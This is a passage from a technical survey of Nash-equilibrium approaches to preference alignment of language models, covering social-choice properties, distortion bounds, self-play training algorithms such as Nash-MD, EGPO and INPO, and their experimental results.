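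Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how much these properties depend on using the win probability itself as the payoff. They replaced it with a function Ψ of the probability and found the exact conditions:

- The policy always gives a reply that beats all others, if there is one, exactly when Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below one half and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above it.
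- If Ψ is continuous at one half, the policy stays within the Smith set exactly when Ψ(t) is also below Ψ(1/2) for t below one half and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, which makes the game symmetric again.

The log-odds, log[t/(1 − t)], meet both conditions. So does counting every majority as a plain win, although that function is not continuous.

Developers' preference models are never exact, but the policy still finds a reply that beats all the others as long as the model correctly predicts which reply the majority prefers in every pair. To keep the policy within the Smith set, the model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair must also add up to 1, and Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not ensure this.

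The conditions determine which replies the policy may give, but not their probabilities. In the three-type example, counting each majority as a win regardless of its margin would give every reply a probability of one third, whatever the sizes of the groups.

Adding an exact duplicate of a reply does not affect the outcome, which is an advantage over Bradley–Terry scores. But a language model mostly produces paraphrases, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that these can change the Nash policy however similar they are. Reward models can handle paraphrases better. Procaccia and colleagues, whose theorem the survey sets out, weight each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closest to it, so that a group of paraphrases gets little weight and has little effect on the learned scores. This guarantee depends on a good measure of how similar two replies are.

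All these results assume exact preferences and a policy that can assign any probabilities to replies for each prompt. Real networks use the same parameters for every reply. The survey includes a proof by Ge and colleagues that if a reward model's score has to be a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one reply above another even though *every* annotator prefers the second. A preference model also shares its parameters across replies, so it could well make similar mistakes.

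### Matching the spread of opinion

A policy can satisfy all of these criteria and still ignore a large minority. If 51% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the Nash policy always gives A. The previous section's example compared a list, a prose answer and a misspelt copy of the prose answer. The Nash policy would always give the list, because 55% of people prefer it to each of the others.

Xiao and colleagues, whose proposal Shi and colleagues take up, think a policy should reflect such splits. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, their *preference-matching* policy is

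π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(y′))

If 51% of people prefer one of two replies, a preference-matching policy gives that reply 51% of the time and the other 49%. The Nash policy does not match preferences in this way, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because one reply then normally beats all the others and the policy always gives that reply. Reward maximisation without a penalty also fails to match preferences.

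Shi and colleagues consider payoffs that are smooth functions of the pairwise preferences and do not depend on the number of possible replies, which developers rarely know. They prove that no such payoff makes the matching policy the game's only equilibrium in every case.

The theorem applies to games without a KL penalty. Koriyama and Liang (2026) show in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that with log-odds as the payoff and Bradley–Terry preferences, the penalised equilibrium is the same as the RLHF solution. If τ = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, that solution is the matching policy. No real language model is uniform over all texts, so in practice the result would also depend on the reference policy's probabilities.

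Whether matching is a good aim depends on why people disagree. Matching makes sense for jokes or writing styles. But if 30% of annotators prefer the wrong answer to a factual question, a matching policy would give that answer 30% of the time, whereas the Nash policy would never give it.

### Average satisfaction

The best theoretical argument for the Nash policy comes from Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, who ask how satisfied users are on average. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each reply and compares replies according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

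P(user prefers y to y′) = σ(β[u(y) − u(y′)])

A higher β means more decisive users. At β = 5, a user picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy.

For the Nash policy, the distortion is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

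At β = 5 this is 2.53, so the Nash policy always achieves at least 39% of the best possible average. At β = 10 the guarantee falls to 20%.

The proof is short. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is L = 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and β is ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. If U(π) is the average utility of a policy, these two slopes limit how far win rates and utilities can diverge:

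P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ β[L·U(π) − ℓ·U(π′)]

Now let π be the Nash policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins against π′ at least half the time, so the left side is not negative, and the distortion U(π′)/U(π) is at most L/ℓ. The same argument works if both policies must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee less distortion if each user makes only one comparison. Without a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in β. With a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially.

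Their example of exponential growth has three replies, a, b and c. Most users like c best, get a little from a, and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, and b wins slightly more of them than a does because of the minority. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference policy almost never gives c, the constrained policy can effectively choose only between a and b, and it chooses b, which hardly anyone wants. The Nash policy avoids this because it uses the direct comparison between a and b.

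This is an advantage, but the example needs training comparisons that differ greatly from the reference policy's replies. When the two match, Gölz and colleagues do not know whether RLHF can do worse than its lower bound of roughly β. These are also worst-case results, so they do not show which method would please typical users more.

### Narrow wins and strong preferences

The lower bound that Gölz and colleagues prove relies on a population in which a minority cares much more than the majority. A small change to that population shows that the reply with the highest average utility can lose to every alternative. Suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from reply A and nothing from any other reply, while the remaining 81% get nothing from A and 0.1 from any other reply. At β = 5, A wins 49.5% of its comparisons with each alternative. Because it loses to all of them, the Nash policy never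 gives it. The average utility is then 0.081, whereas always giving A would achieve 0.19.

If the minority were slightly larger, at 19.9%, every pair of replies would tie. Single comparisons from anonymous users would then not distinguish A from the other replies, and no training method could pick it out. The problem is therefore partly in the data, because comparisons record which reply a person prefers but little about how much the choice matters to them.

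Richer data could help other methods, but not the Nash policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results in which, under some assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what types of people make up the population. The time an annotator takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel. The Nash policy depends only on the overall win rate of each pair, so it ignores which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the Nash policy's distortion bound does not improve however many comparisons each user makes.

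### A mixture is not a personal reply

The Nash policy's randomness does not depend on who is asking. In the three-rater cycle, it gives each rater their favourite reply a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time. A policy conditioned on the rater's identity could give each rater their favourite every time. A policy can therefore produce diverse replies and still often give each user a reply other than the one they prefer.

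A random mixture is most useful when the same people ask many times and value variety, as in creative writing. For other cases, the survey lists alternatives such as showing the user more than one reply, training separate reward models for groups with different preferences, or estimating each user's reward from a handful of their choices. But personalisation can narrow what people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

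### Replacing the opponent with a Markov chain

Koriyama and Liang object that a worst-case opponent makes the goal too pessimistic, and that improving a reply is more naturally a sequence of steps. In their method, the model starts from one reply and moves to another with probability

K(y′ | y) = μ(y′) exp(u(y′, y)) / Z(y)

where u(y′, y) is large if people tend to prefer y′ to y. It could be the log-odds of that preference. Repeating the step many times produces a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which each reply depends only on the one before. The training goal is the chain's stationary distribution, the set of probabilities that another step leaves unchanged. There is no max-min problem to solve.

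When u is a difference between two scores, one step is enough to reach the RLHF solution with τ = 1. When preferences contain cycles, the chain and the penalised Nash policy (with u as its payoff) both differ from that solution. Koriyama and Liang prove that if the cyclic part is small, the two goals differ by a much smaller amount, and that two steps of either method capture most of the effect.

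In the three-type example with log-odds and a uniform reference policy, the chain settles at 0.353, 0.321 and 0.327, and the penalised Nash policy at 0.357, 0.319 and 0.324. The choice between these goals therefore matters little when cycles are weak, and a developer could reasonably pick whichever takes less compute. Both give some probability to every reply the reference policy can produce, including replies that lose to all the others.

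### Looking beyond the average win rate

A reply that wins half its comparisons against every reply the opponent gives has the same average win rate as one that wins 90% against half of the opponent's replies and 10% against the rest. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by replacing the average in its objective with a *risk measure*, a summary that gives bad outcomes more weight. If the measure is the average over the worst half of cases, the first reply still scores 50% and the second only 10%.

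The equilibrium keeps its earlier form, with the risk-adjusted win rate in place of P(y ≻ π). The two players' adjusted payoffs no longer add up to a constant, so the argument that the game's value is one half no longer holds. Horwitz and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty there is still exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, so training can still use a single model. They report no significant loss in average win rate and consistent gains in safety.

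Their motivation is that an average can hide harm to a small number of users, such as people vulnerable to manipulation. But the version they analyse in most detail measures risk over the opponent's replies, and a reply that does well against all of those could still be terrible for a few users. The framework also allows a risk measure over groups of annotators, which fits the motivation better.

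### Allowing for errors in the preferences

A Nash policy can also depend on majorities too small to trust. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, add a second minimum to the objective:

max_π min_π′ min_{p ∈ 𝒫} P_p(π ≻ π′), with the usual KL terms

Here p is a table of preference probabilities, and 𝒫 contains every table within a chosen distance of the estimated one. The adversary now picks both the opponent and the least favourable table in 𝒫.

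Suppose A beats B in an estimated 51% of comparisons, but anything from 46% to 56% is plausible. The ordinary Nash policy always gives A, and if the true figure is 46%, it wins only 46% of the time against B. Without the KL terms, the robust policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which guarantees a win rate of at least 47.6% for any true figure in that range. Even if every user agrees on which reply is better, the robust policy can mix the two because the data are too uncertain to show which one it is.

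This protection makes the game much harder to solve. When the adversary controls the preferences as well as the opponent, the minimax theorem no longer applies, a unique equilibrium is no longer guaranteed, and computing the worst case exactly can be intractable. Ahmed and colleagues instead solve an approximation whose value exceeds the true worst case by at most a small error they can control. On summarisation, outside model judges preferred the robust policy to Nash-MD in five of six configurations. The developer still has to choose the size of 𝒫. If it is too small, it may not contain the true preferences, and if it is too large, the policy gives up real advantages to guard against unlikely errors.

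## Self-play algorithms for single-turn Nash policies

The penalised Nash policy appears on both sides of its own formula, so training has to approach it step by step. *Self-play* algorithms compare the model's replies with each other, or with those of a close variant of the model, and make the winning replies more likely.

### Why simple updates go in circles

The simplest update raises the probability of each reply according to its win rate against the current policy:

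π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

where η is again the step size. In the three-rater cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If the policy mostly gives A, then C has the highest win rate and becomes more common. Once C is common, B does best, and after that A does. The equilibrium gives each reply a third of the time, and the policy moves round it.

The policy also drifts outwards as it circles. Because the equilibrium π⋆ ties with every policy in this game, the change in its distance from the current policy is

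KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) = log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η[P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])

The term in square brackets averages zero under π_t, since any policy wins half the time against itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the sum is at least 1. Its logarithm is therefore never negative, which means the distance never shrinks.

The average over a long run of policies does approach the equilibrium. To see why, consider the *regret*, which measures how much better the best fixed policy would have done against the same sequence of opponents:

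regret = max_π (1/T) Σ_t P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2

The first term is the best possible win rate against a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random for each reply. If the regret is 0.01, no opponent beats that mixture more than 51% of the time. Swamy and colleagues used this argument to justify self-play with a single learner. Researchers often report the *duality gap* instead. Without KL terms, it is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half, or 0.02 here.

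The mixture is hard to store when the policies are language models. A thousand copies of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Averaging the parameters saves space but generally produces a different policy from the average of the policies. Developers would therefore like *last-iterate convergence*, a guarantee that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

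### How Nash-MD works

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to have this property. The name refers to mirror descent, a standard family of optimisation methods. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Form a *geometric mixture* of the current policy and the reference policy: π_t^μ(y) = π_t(y)^{1−ητ} μ(y)^{ητ} / Z.
2. Find each reply's win rate against this mixture, P(y ≻ π_t^μ).
3. Reweight the mixture exponentially: π_{t+1}(y) = π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t^μ)) / Z.

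In the previous section's example, A beats B 60% of the time, the reference policy gives A 10% of the time, and τ is 0.1. Let L be the logarithm of the ratio of A's current odds to its starting odds. With η = 1, the mixing step removes a tenth of L, and the reweighting step adds 0.1, because A's win rate is always 0.1 higher than B's. L therefore goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, approaching 1, where the two changes cancel. At that point the odds are 2.72 times their starting value and the policy gives A 23% of the time, which is the equilibrium of the penalised game.

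The proof rests on one inequality:

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The distance shrinks by a constant factor because π⋆ scores at least one half against the mixture in the penalised game. The second term is the error from taking a step of finite size. With a constant η the bound stalls at 2η/τ, so Munos and colleagues use steps that shrink over time, η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), and obtain

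KL(π⋆ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

With τ = 0.1 this is 800/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 iterations. An untrained model already has a divergence of at most 5, because π⋆ could not score one half against the reference policy if its penalty exceeded 0.5. The bound falls below 5 only after about 160 iterations. Its main advantage is that it does not depend on the number of possible replies.

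### Online mirror descent

*Online mirror descent* (OMD) is an older algorithm that differs from Nash-MD only in the opponent. It reweights the same mixture, but uses win rates against the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

The standard analysis of OMD bounds the regret, which falls in proportion to 1/√T, so it applies only to the average policy. Munos and colleagues point out that the proof for MTPO, the whole-conversation algorithm, also gives last-iterate convergence for this update. But the speed of convergence depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives any possible reply, which is tiny for text.

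The circling stops mainly because of the penalty that pulls the policy towards the reference policy. In the three-rater cycle with a uniform reference policy and η = 1, OMD spirals inwards near the equilibrium if τ is 0.1 and outwards if τ is 0.001. Nash-MD does the same at this step size, because its mixture puts so little weight on the reference policy that it is almost identical to the current policy. A weak penalty therefore requires small steps with either algorithm.

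### The summarisation test

For a real model, Munos and colleagues replaced the exact update with a policy gradient. The current policy writes y, the opponent writes y′, and training moves the parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y | x) × [P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x))]

This makes a reply more likely if its lead over one half exceeds its penalty.

The trained version departs from the theorem in three ways. It forms the mixture one token at a time by averaging the two models' log-probabilities for the next token, which differs from mixing the probabilities of whole replies. It takes a single gradient step where the theorem assumes an exact solution. It also gives the reference policy a fixed weight, β, instead of the shrinking ητ. At β = 0 the model plays against itself, and at β = 1 it plays against the reference policy.

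The test used Reddit summaries and a preference model with 3 billion parameters. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, then compared the trained policies against one another.

| Win rate (%) by β | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the RLHF baseline | 48.9 | 59.8 | 51.9 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 | 28.4 | 14.8 |
| Against self-play (β = 0) | 50.0 | 59.2 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 49.9 | 45.1 | 31.0 | 21.1 |

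Mixtures with a modest share of the reference policy did best, and the one with β = 0.125 beat every other model in the test. Playing only against the reference policy clearly worked badly, presumably because the model soon wins nearly every comparison and learns little more. The evidence that mixing beats plain self-play is weaker. The mixture with β = 0.25 only tied with self-play, even though the settings on either side of it did better, which suggests that chance moves these figures by several points.

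Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to rank their approach against RLHF, and they did not tune each method separately. The RLHF baseline also learned from a reward model, while the other methods learned from a preference model whose peak accuracy on test comparisons was slightly higher (about 78% against 76%). The experiment shows that Nash-MD can train a language model, but not that its objective is better than RLHF's.

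### Turning the update into a loss on pairs

Many later methods avoid policy gradients by using the step that led to DPO and REFUEL. Taking logarithms of the OMD update and subtracting one reply from another removes Z. If h(y, y′) stands for

log[π(y)/π_t^μ(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_t^μ(y′)]

then the new policy has to satisfy

h(y, y′) = η[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)]

A developer can fit this by regression, but each win rate on the right-hand side is an average over every response the current policy might generate. The methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing that average exactly.

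**Online IPO** starts from a loss called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which originally used a fixed opponent. Calandriello and colleagues proposed the online version in 2024, in which the current policy supplies samples. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write it in a general form:

( log[π(y)/μ(y)] − log[π(y′)/μ(y′)] − (1/τ)[P(y ≻ π) − P(y′ ≻ π)] )²

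The loss is zero for every pair exactly when π is the penalised equilibrium. In training, the current policy generates a third reply, y″, and the results of comparing y with y″ and y′ with y″ replace the win rates. These results are noisy, but the gradient is correct on average. A gradient step on this loss is exactly an OMD step if each reply has its own adjustable score and the pairs are drawn uniformly from all possible replies. Uniform samples of text would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues approximate them by sampling at a high temperature from the ten most likely tokens at each position.

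**SPPO** (self-play preference optimisation; Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates each reply's win rate from a sample of opponents and adjusts the reply's probability accordingly. Its main approximation is the small sample. With five opponents and a judge that only names a winner, an estimate near one half has a standard error of 0.22, while the true win rates of two decent replies may differ by 0.1. The convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

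**INPO**, or iterative Nash policy optimisation, doesn't estimate win rates at all. A reply's win rate against the current policy is simply how often it wins when that policy writes the other reply. If the policy writes both replies in a pair, the winner is enough, and the loss becomes

(h(y⁺, y⁻) − η/2)²

Over many random pairs, this has the same minimum as the regression on exact win rates. The equivalence is no longer exact if the developer selects pairs, as Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They ran INPO with eight replies per prompt and kept the 70% of pairs with the largest reward differences. Zhou and colleagues add that INPO's convergence proof assumes the policy never moves far from the reference policy during training, which nobody has verified.

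### Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues published in 2024, treats the win rate against the current policy as a reward, r_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t). Its loss is a cross-entropy, which trains the policy to match one probability to another:

- target: σ(r_t(y) − r_t(y′))
- prediction: σ((1/η) log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − (1/η) log[π(y′)/π_t(y′)])

The exact version has no pull towards a fixed reference policy, so it is the simple update from the start of this section, and only the average of its policies converges. Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact step produces a policy that beats the last one at least half the time. This doesn't guarantee overall progress, because a policy can cycle from A to C to B and back to A while improving on its predecessor at every step.

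In the practical version, the model writes several replies to each prompt, a stronger teacher model adds a "gold" reply, and an annotator model rates them all. The method keeps pairs whose ratings differ by a wide margin and trains on them with the ordinary DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target probability can't exceed σ(1), or 0.73, unless the developer rescales the rewards. This conflicts with the justification for the DPO loss, which is that the target should be close to 1 for pairs with a wide margin. A two-point gap on a rating scale also isn't a measured gap in win rate. The algorithm therefore amounts to DPO repeated on fresh samples.

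Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation in 2026, based on experiments they ran in 2024. They trained two models for three iterations on prompts from UltraFeedback and measured win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. The win rates are statistically corrected for length because judges tend to favour longer replies.

| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Before training | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Ordinary DPO |
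|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 45.3 | 37.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 18.4 | 7.1 |

These are large gains, but each comes from a single run, and GPT-4o wrote the gold replies, rated the candidates, served as the opponent and judged the result. Some of the improvement may therefore come from sounding more like GPT-4o. When larger open-weight models rated the candidates and GPT-4o still judged the result, the gains were 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral. The average reply also grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. Nobody has validated the length correction for replies that long.

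The trained Llama model scored above the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which reached 41.4%. This is not a sign of a better algorithm, because Tsai and colleagues note that SimPO, which is not designed to find an equilibrium, also lifted an 8B Llama model above its 70B counterpart on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard.

In a separate configuration, the full method scored 43.9%. Removing the teacher's gold replies lowered this to 37.0%, about the same as ordinary DPO, and erased more than half of the gain over the original model. Always treating the teacher's reply as the winner lowered the score to 35.2%, perhaps because the model's own replies were often better by the later iterations. By the third iteration, the Llama model's average rating was slightly higher than the teacher's. Varying the number of samples from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points.

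These results provide little evidence about the value of an equilibrium, because the annotator's ratings cannot form a cycle, the loss is DPO's, and Tsai and colleagues tested individual checkpoints instead of the average policy that the theorem covers. The results are good evidence for repeated DPO with fresh samples and a strong teacher. SPPO and online DPO score below the untrained Llama model in their table, but they tuned only the learning rate for those two methods and draw no conclusions about either.

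### Looking one step ahead

Several of these methods define the next policy as the exact minimum of a loss, whereas in practice training takes a few gradient steps and moves on. The errors can build up from one iteration to the next. Zhou and colleagues designed EGPO to avoid this inner problem and to converge faster. Each iteration makes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and makes the real step against the trial policy:

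π_{t+1/2}(y) = π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2})) / Z

In a cycle, the trial step reveals which reply is about to become the best answer, and the real step corrects for it. In the three-rater example with η = 1 and τ = 0.001, EGPO spirals inwards, whereas OMD spirals outwards.

With exact win rates, Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π⋆ ‖ π₀)

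The distance shrinks by a constant factor in each iteration (linear convergence), whereas Nash-MD's bound falls only in proportion to 1/T. EGPO compares less well when there are many possible replies, because the theorem requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of replies. With 1,000 replies and τ = 0.1, reaching a divergence of 0.01 takes up to 124,000 iterations of EGPO, against 80,000 of Nash-MD. EGPO's guarantee is better if the developer wants much higher precision, but N is astronomically large for text.

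Noise in the estimated win rates adds 4σ² log(3N)/τ to the bound without slowing convergence. If each win rate came from a single comparison, σ² could be as high as 1/4, which would make the extra term 80 in the same example. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 8,000 comparisons per reply.

The theorem therefore doesn't explain much about language models, and the experiments are a better guide. Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on safety-related prompts. A second fine-tuned copy of the model supplied the preferences and judged the final results. They compared the best two checkpoints of each method. EGPO beat the reference policy in 77% of comparisons, while Nash-MD and OMD, which they also implemented with the IPO loss, beat it in about 73% and 72%. EGPO won 53% to 56% of its direct comparisons with Nash-MD. The policy-gradient version of Nash-MD beat the reference policy only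 55% of the time, so the implementation mattered more than the choice of opponent.

Zhou and colleagues also report non-transitive preferences in these results. A method called MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD directly. The three policies don't form a cycle, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference policy. Even if every reply has a fixed score, averaging over many replies can make one policy do worse than another against the reference policy but win when the two are compared directly.

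### Converging without a penalty

The KL penalty makes convergence easier, but it moves the target away from the original Nash policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), which needs no penalty. Like EGPO, OMWU makes a trial step, but it saves computation by reusing the win rates from the previous iteration. The latest policy may oscillate at first, then converges at a linear rate.

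The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every reply some probability, which means each reply must win exactly half its comparisons against that equilibrium. The three-rater cycle meets this condition, but no real prompt does, because some possible replies are nonsense and lose to any sensible one. The convergence rate also depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, so convergence becomes very slow when there are many replies. Earlier work had a far worse, exponential dependence.

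In simulated games with 10 replies, the duality gap kept shrinking under OMWU, but under the penalised methods it stopped shrinking at a level that depended on τ. OMWU also did best when a small neural network represented the policy in games with 100 replies. SPPO and two other methods that solve an inner problem failed to converge with ten gradient steps per iteration. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

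### Finding replies worth comparing

Most of this theory takes the preference probabilities as known. In practice, training estimates them only for the replies the policy samples, so if the policy never produces an excellent reply, training cannot measure how good that reply is. The penalised equilibrium can multiply a reply's odds by as much as exp(1/(2τ)) if the reply wins all its comparisons. When τ is small, a reply that the reference policy almost never gives can therefore dominate the equilibrium.

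Nan and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for INPO. They construct a game in which INPO, with n samples per round, stays a fixed distance from equilibrium for all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4τ))

At τ = 0.01, this means a 90% chance of making no progress even after 1.8 billion samples. The game is a worst case, and ordinary prompts are much easier. In the same paper, INPO substantially improved a language model with τ = 0.0025, where the bound would imply an impractical number of samples.

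Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy used only to collect informative replies. ENPO chooses this explorer to maximize how much the current policy and some alternative could still disagree, relative to what the existing data rule out. An extra term in the loss raises the probability of the policy's own recent replies, which keeps each update small. Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/τ. The theorem requires a finite set of candidate policies and batches that grow with the cube of the round number, so the algorithm is impractical as analyzed.

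A variant, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with a substitute that takes less computation. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times in each configuration and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Before this training, the model scored 34.8%.

| Average win rate (%) by step size | Default | 2 × default | 4 × default | 8 × default |
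|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 53.7 | 52.1 | 46.3 | 30.2 |
| DENPO | 52.0 | 52.6 | 57.6 | 58.3 |

DENPO's best result is 4.6 points above INPO's, and the standard deviation across runs was about 1 point or less for both. DENPO was no better at the default step size, so its advantage comes from tolerating large steps. The stabilising term alone could explain that, without exploration, and the two methods also sampled and selected their training pairs differently. A scalar reward model supplied the preferences, so here too the training signal contained no preference cycles.

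No language-model experiment described so far measured the duality gap, the quantity that most of the theorems are about. Measuring it would require finding the strongest possible opponent, which is another training problem. The experiments instead report win rates against a few chosen models, and a policy can do well against all of them but still be easy for another policy to beat.

### More opponents, or no training

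Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation (MNPO), from 2026, extends self-play by training a policy against several opponents at once, such as its own earlier versions or different models. The minimax theorem covers two players with opposed interests, so its guarantees don't automatically carry over to games with more players.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and looks for an equilibrium when a user asks a question. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes Best-of-Nash, which samples several replies, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and solves the resulting small game by linear programming. It then picks the user's reply at random according to the equilibrium probabilities.

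For larger numbers of candidates, Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with repeated exponential updates and averages the resulting policies. Convergence of the average is good enough here because each policy is a short list of probabilities, which is easy to store.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C measures how poorly the base model covers the possible replies. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But C is the worst case over all policies, so it equals 1 divided by the probability of the base model's least likely reply. For text, this puts the bound far above 1, the largest possible gap, so it guarantees nothing. In tests on three preference datasets, both methods did substantially better than the base model,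 and on Reddit summaries they matched the win rate of fine-tuned models.

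## Nash policies for whole conversations

The same definition of a Nash policy applies to whole conversations. P(π ≻ π′) becomes the chance that a person prefers a complete conversation with π to one with π′ that began with the same prompt. Finding a Nash policy is harder in this setting because the model controls only its own replies, and each pair of conversations gets only one judgment, after the last turn.

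### Two conversations as one game

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turned the problem into a *Markov game*, in which two players each make a series of choices. Their construction has three rules:

1. Each player holds a conversation with its own copy of the user.
2. Neither player can read the other's conversation.
3. When both conversations have ended, a judge compares them. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0.

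The second rule keeps the solution usable in deployment, where a model has no other conversation to read. Without this rule, a player could read the other conversation and, when preferences form a cycle, steer towards an ending that beats it. Wang and colleagues prove that if neither player can gain by changing its policy under these rules, both policies are Nash policies for the original problem.

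From either player's side, the game is an ordinary Markov decision process, except that the reward for a given conversation changes whenever the opponent's policy does. Researchers already had low-regret algorithms for such problems, which work even when an adversary chooses the rewards. Wang and colleagues have each player run one of them, with the verdict as the reward for the last step and zero for every other step. If the states and actions are few enough to list, reaching a duality gap of ε takes at most about

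|S|² |A| H³ / ε²

pairs of conversations, ignoring logarithmic factors, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

Real conversations have far too many states for this. With only ten possible wordings per message, the nine messages after the opening prompt of a five-turn conversation allow a billion transcripts, and the bound grows with the square of that number. A second version describes states and actions by d known features instead of listing them. Its bound grows as d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so halving the error takes 128 times as many conversations. Wang and colleagues ran no experiments and left open whether an ordinary single-player learner could solve the problem.

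### Winning more often or scoring higher

Wang and colleagues also point out a complication that users introduce. If every conversation has a hidden score and people's preferences depend only on the difference between scores, the Nash policy is the one with the highest average score, provided that the same replies always lead to the same conversation. Swamy and colleagues state this equivalence without the proviso, but the proviso matters in dialogue because users can respond differently to the same reply.

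The ambiguous request from earlier sections shows how the two goals can favor different responses. The clarifying question has the higher average score, but if the judge always prefers the conversation with the higher score, the guess wins more often and the Nash policy always guesses. If the judge's choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same scores, the question wins 58% of comparisons and the Nash policy always asks. The results differ because a more decisive judge's choices depend less on the size of the score difference.

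### One player is enough

Swamy and colleagues showed that one learner can replace two. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), is different from the single-turn method SPPO. Suppose two players start with the same policy and use the same learning algorithm. Because the game is symmetric, they face the same rewards and make the same update each time, so their policies stay identical. A developer can therefore train one policy against itself, which saves the memory for a second network and avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

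In SPO, a conversation's reward is its win rate against other conversations from the current policy. The theoretical version works out the resulting Q-value of each reply at each history, then raises the probability of replies with high Q-values by an exponential factor. After T iterations, the average policy is within

8H √(log|A| / T)

of a Nash policy, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1 and a certain loss as −1. With ten turns and 1,000 possible replies per turn, lowering this to 0.1 takes about 4.4 million iterations. To use the average policy, a developer would pick one of the T policies at random before a conversation starts and keep it until the end.

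The practical version compares each new run with a queue of 10 to 100 recent runs. It divides the run's win rate equally among its steps and uses these shares as rewards in a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This leaves the best policy unchanged, because the rewards still add up to the win rate. But the queue works only if every run starts from the same situation. A language model receives many different prompts, so training would require generating and comparing several conversations for each one.

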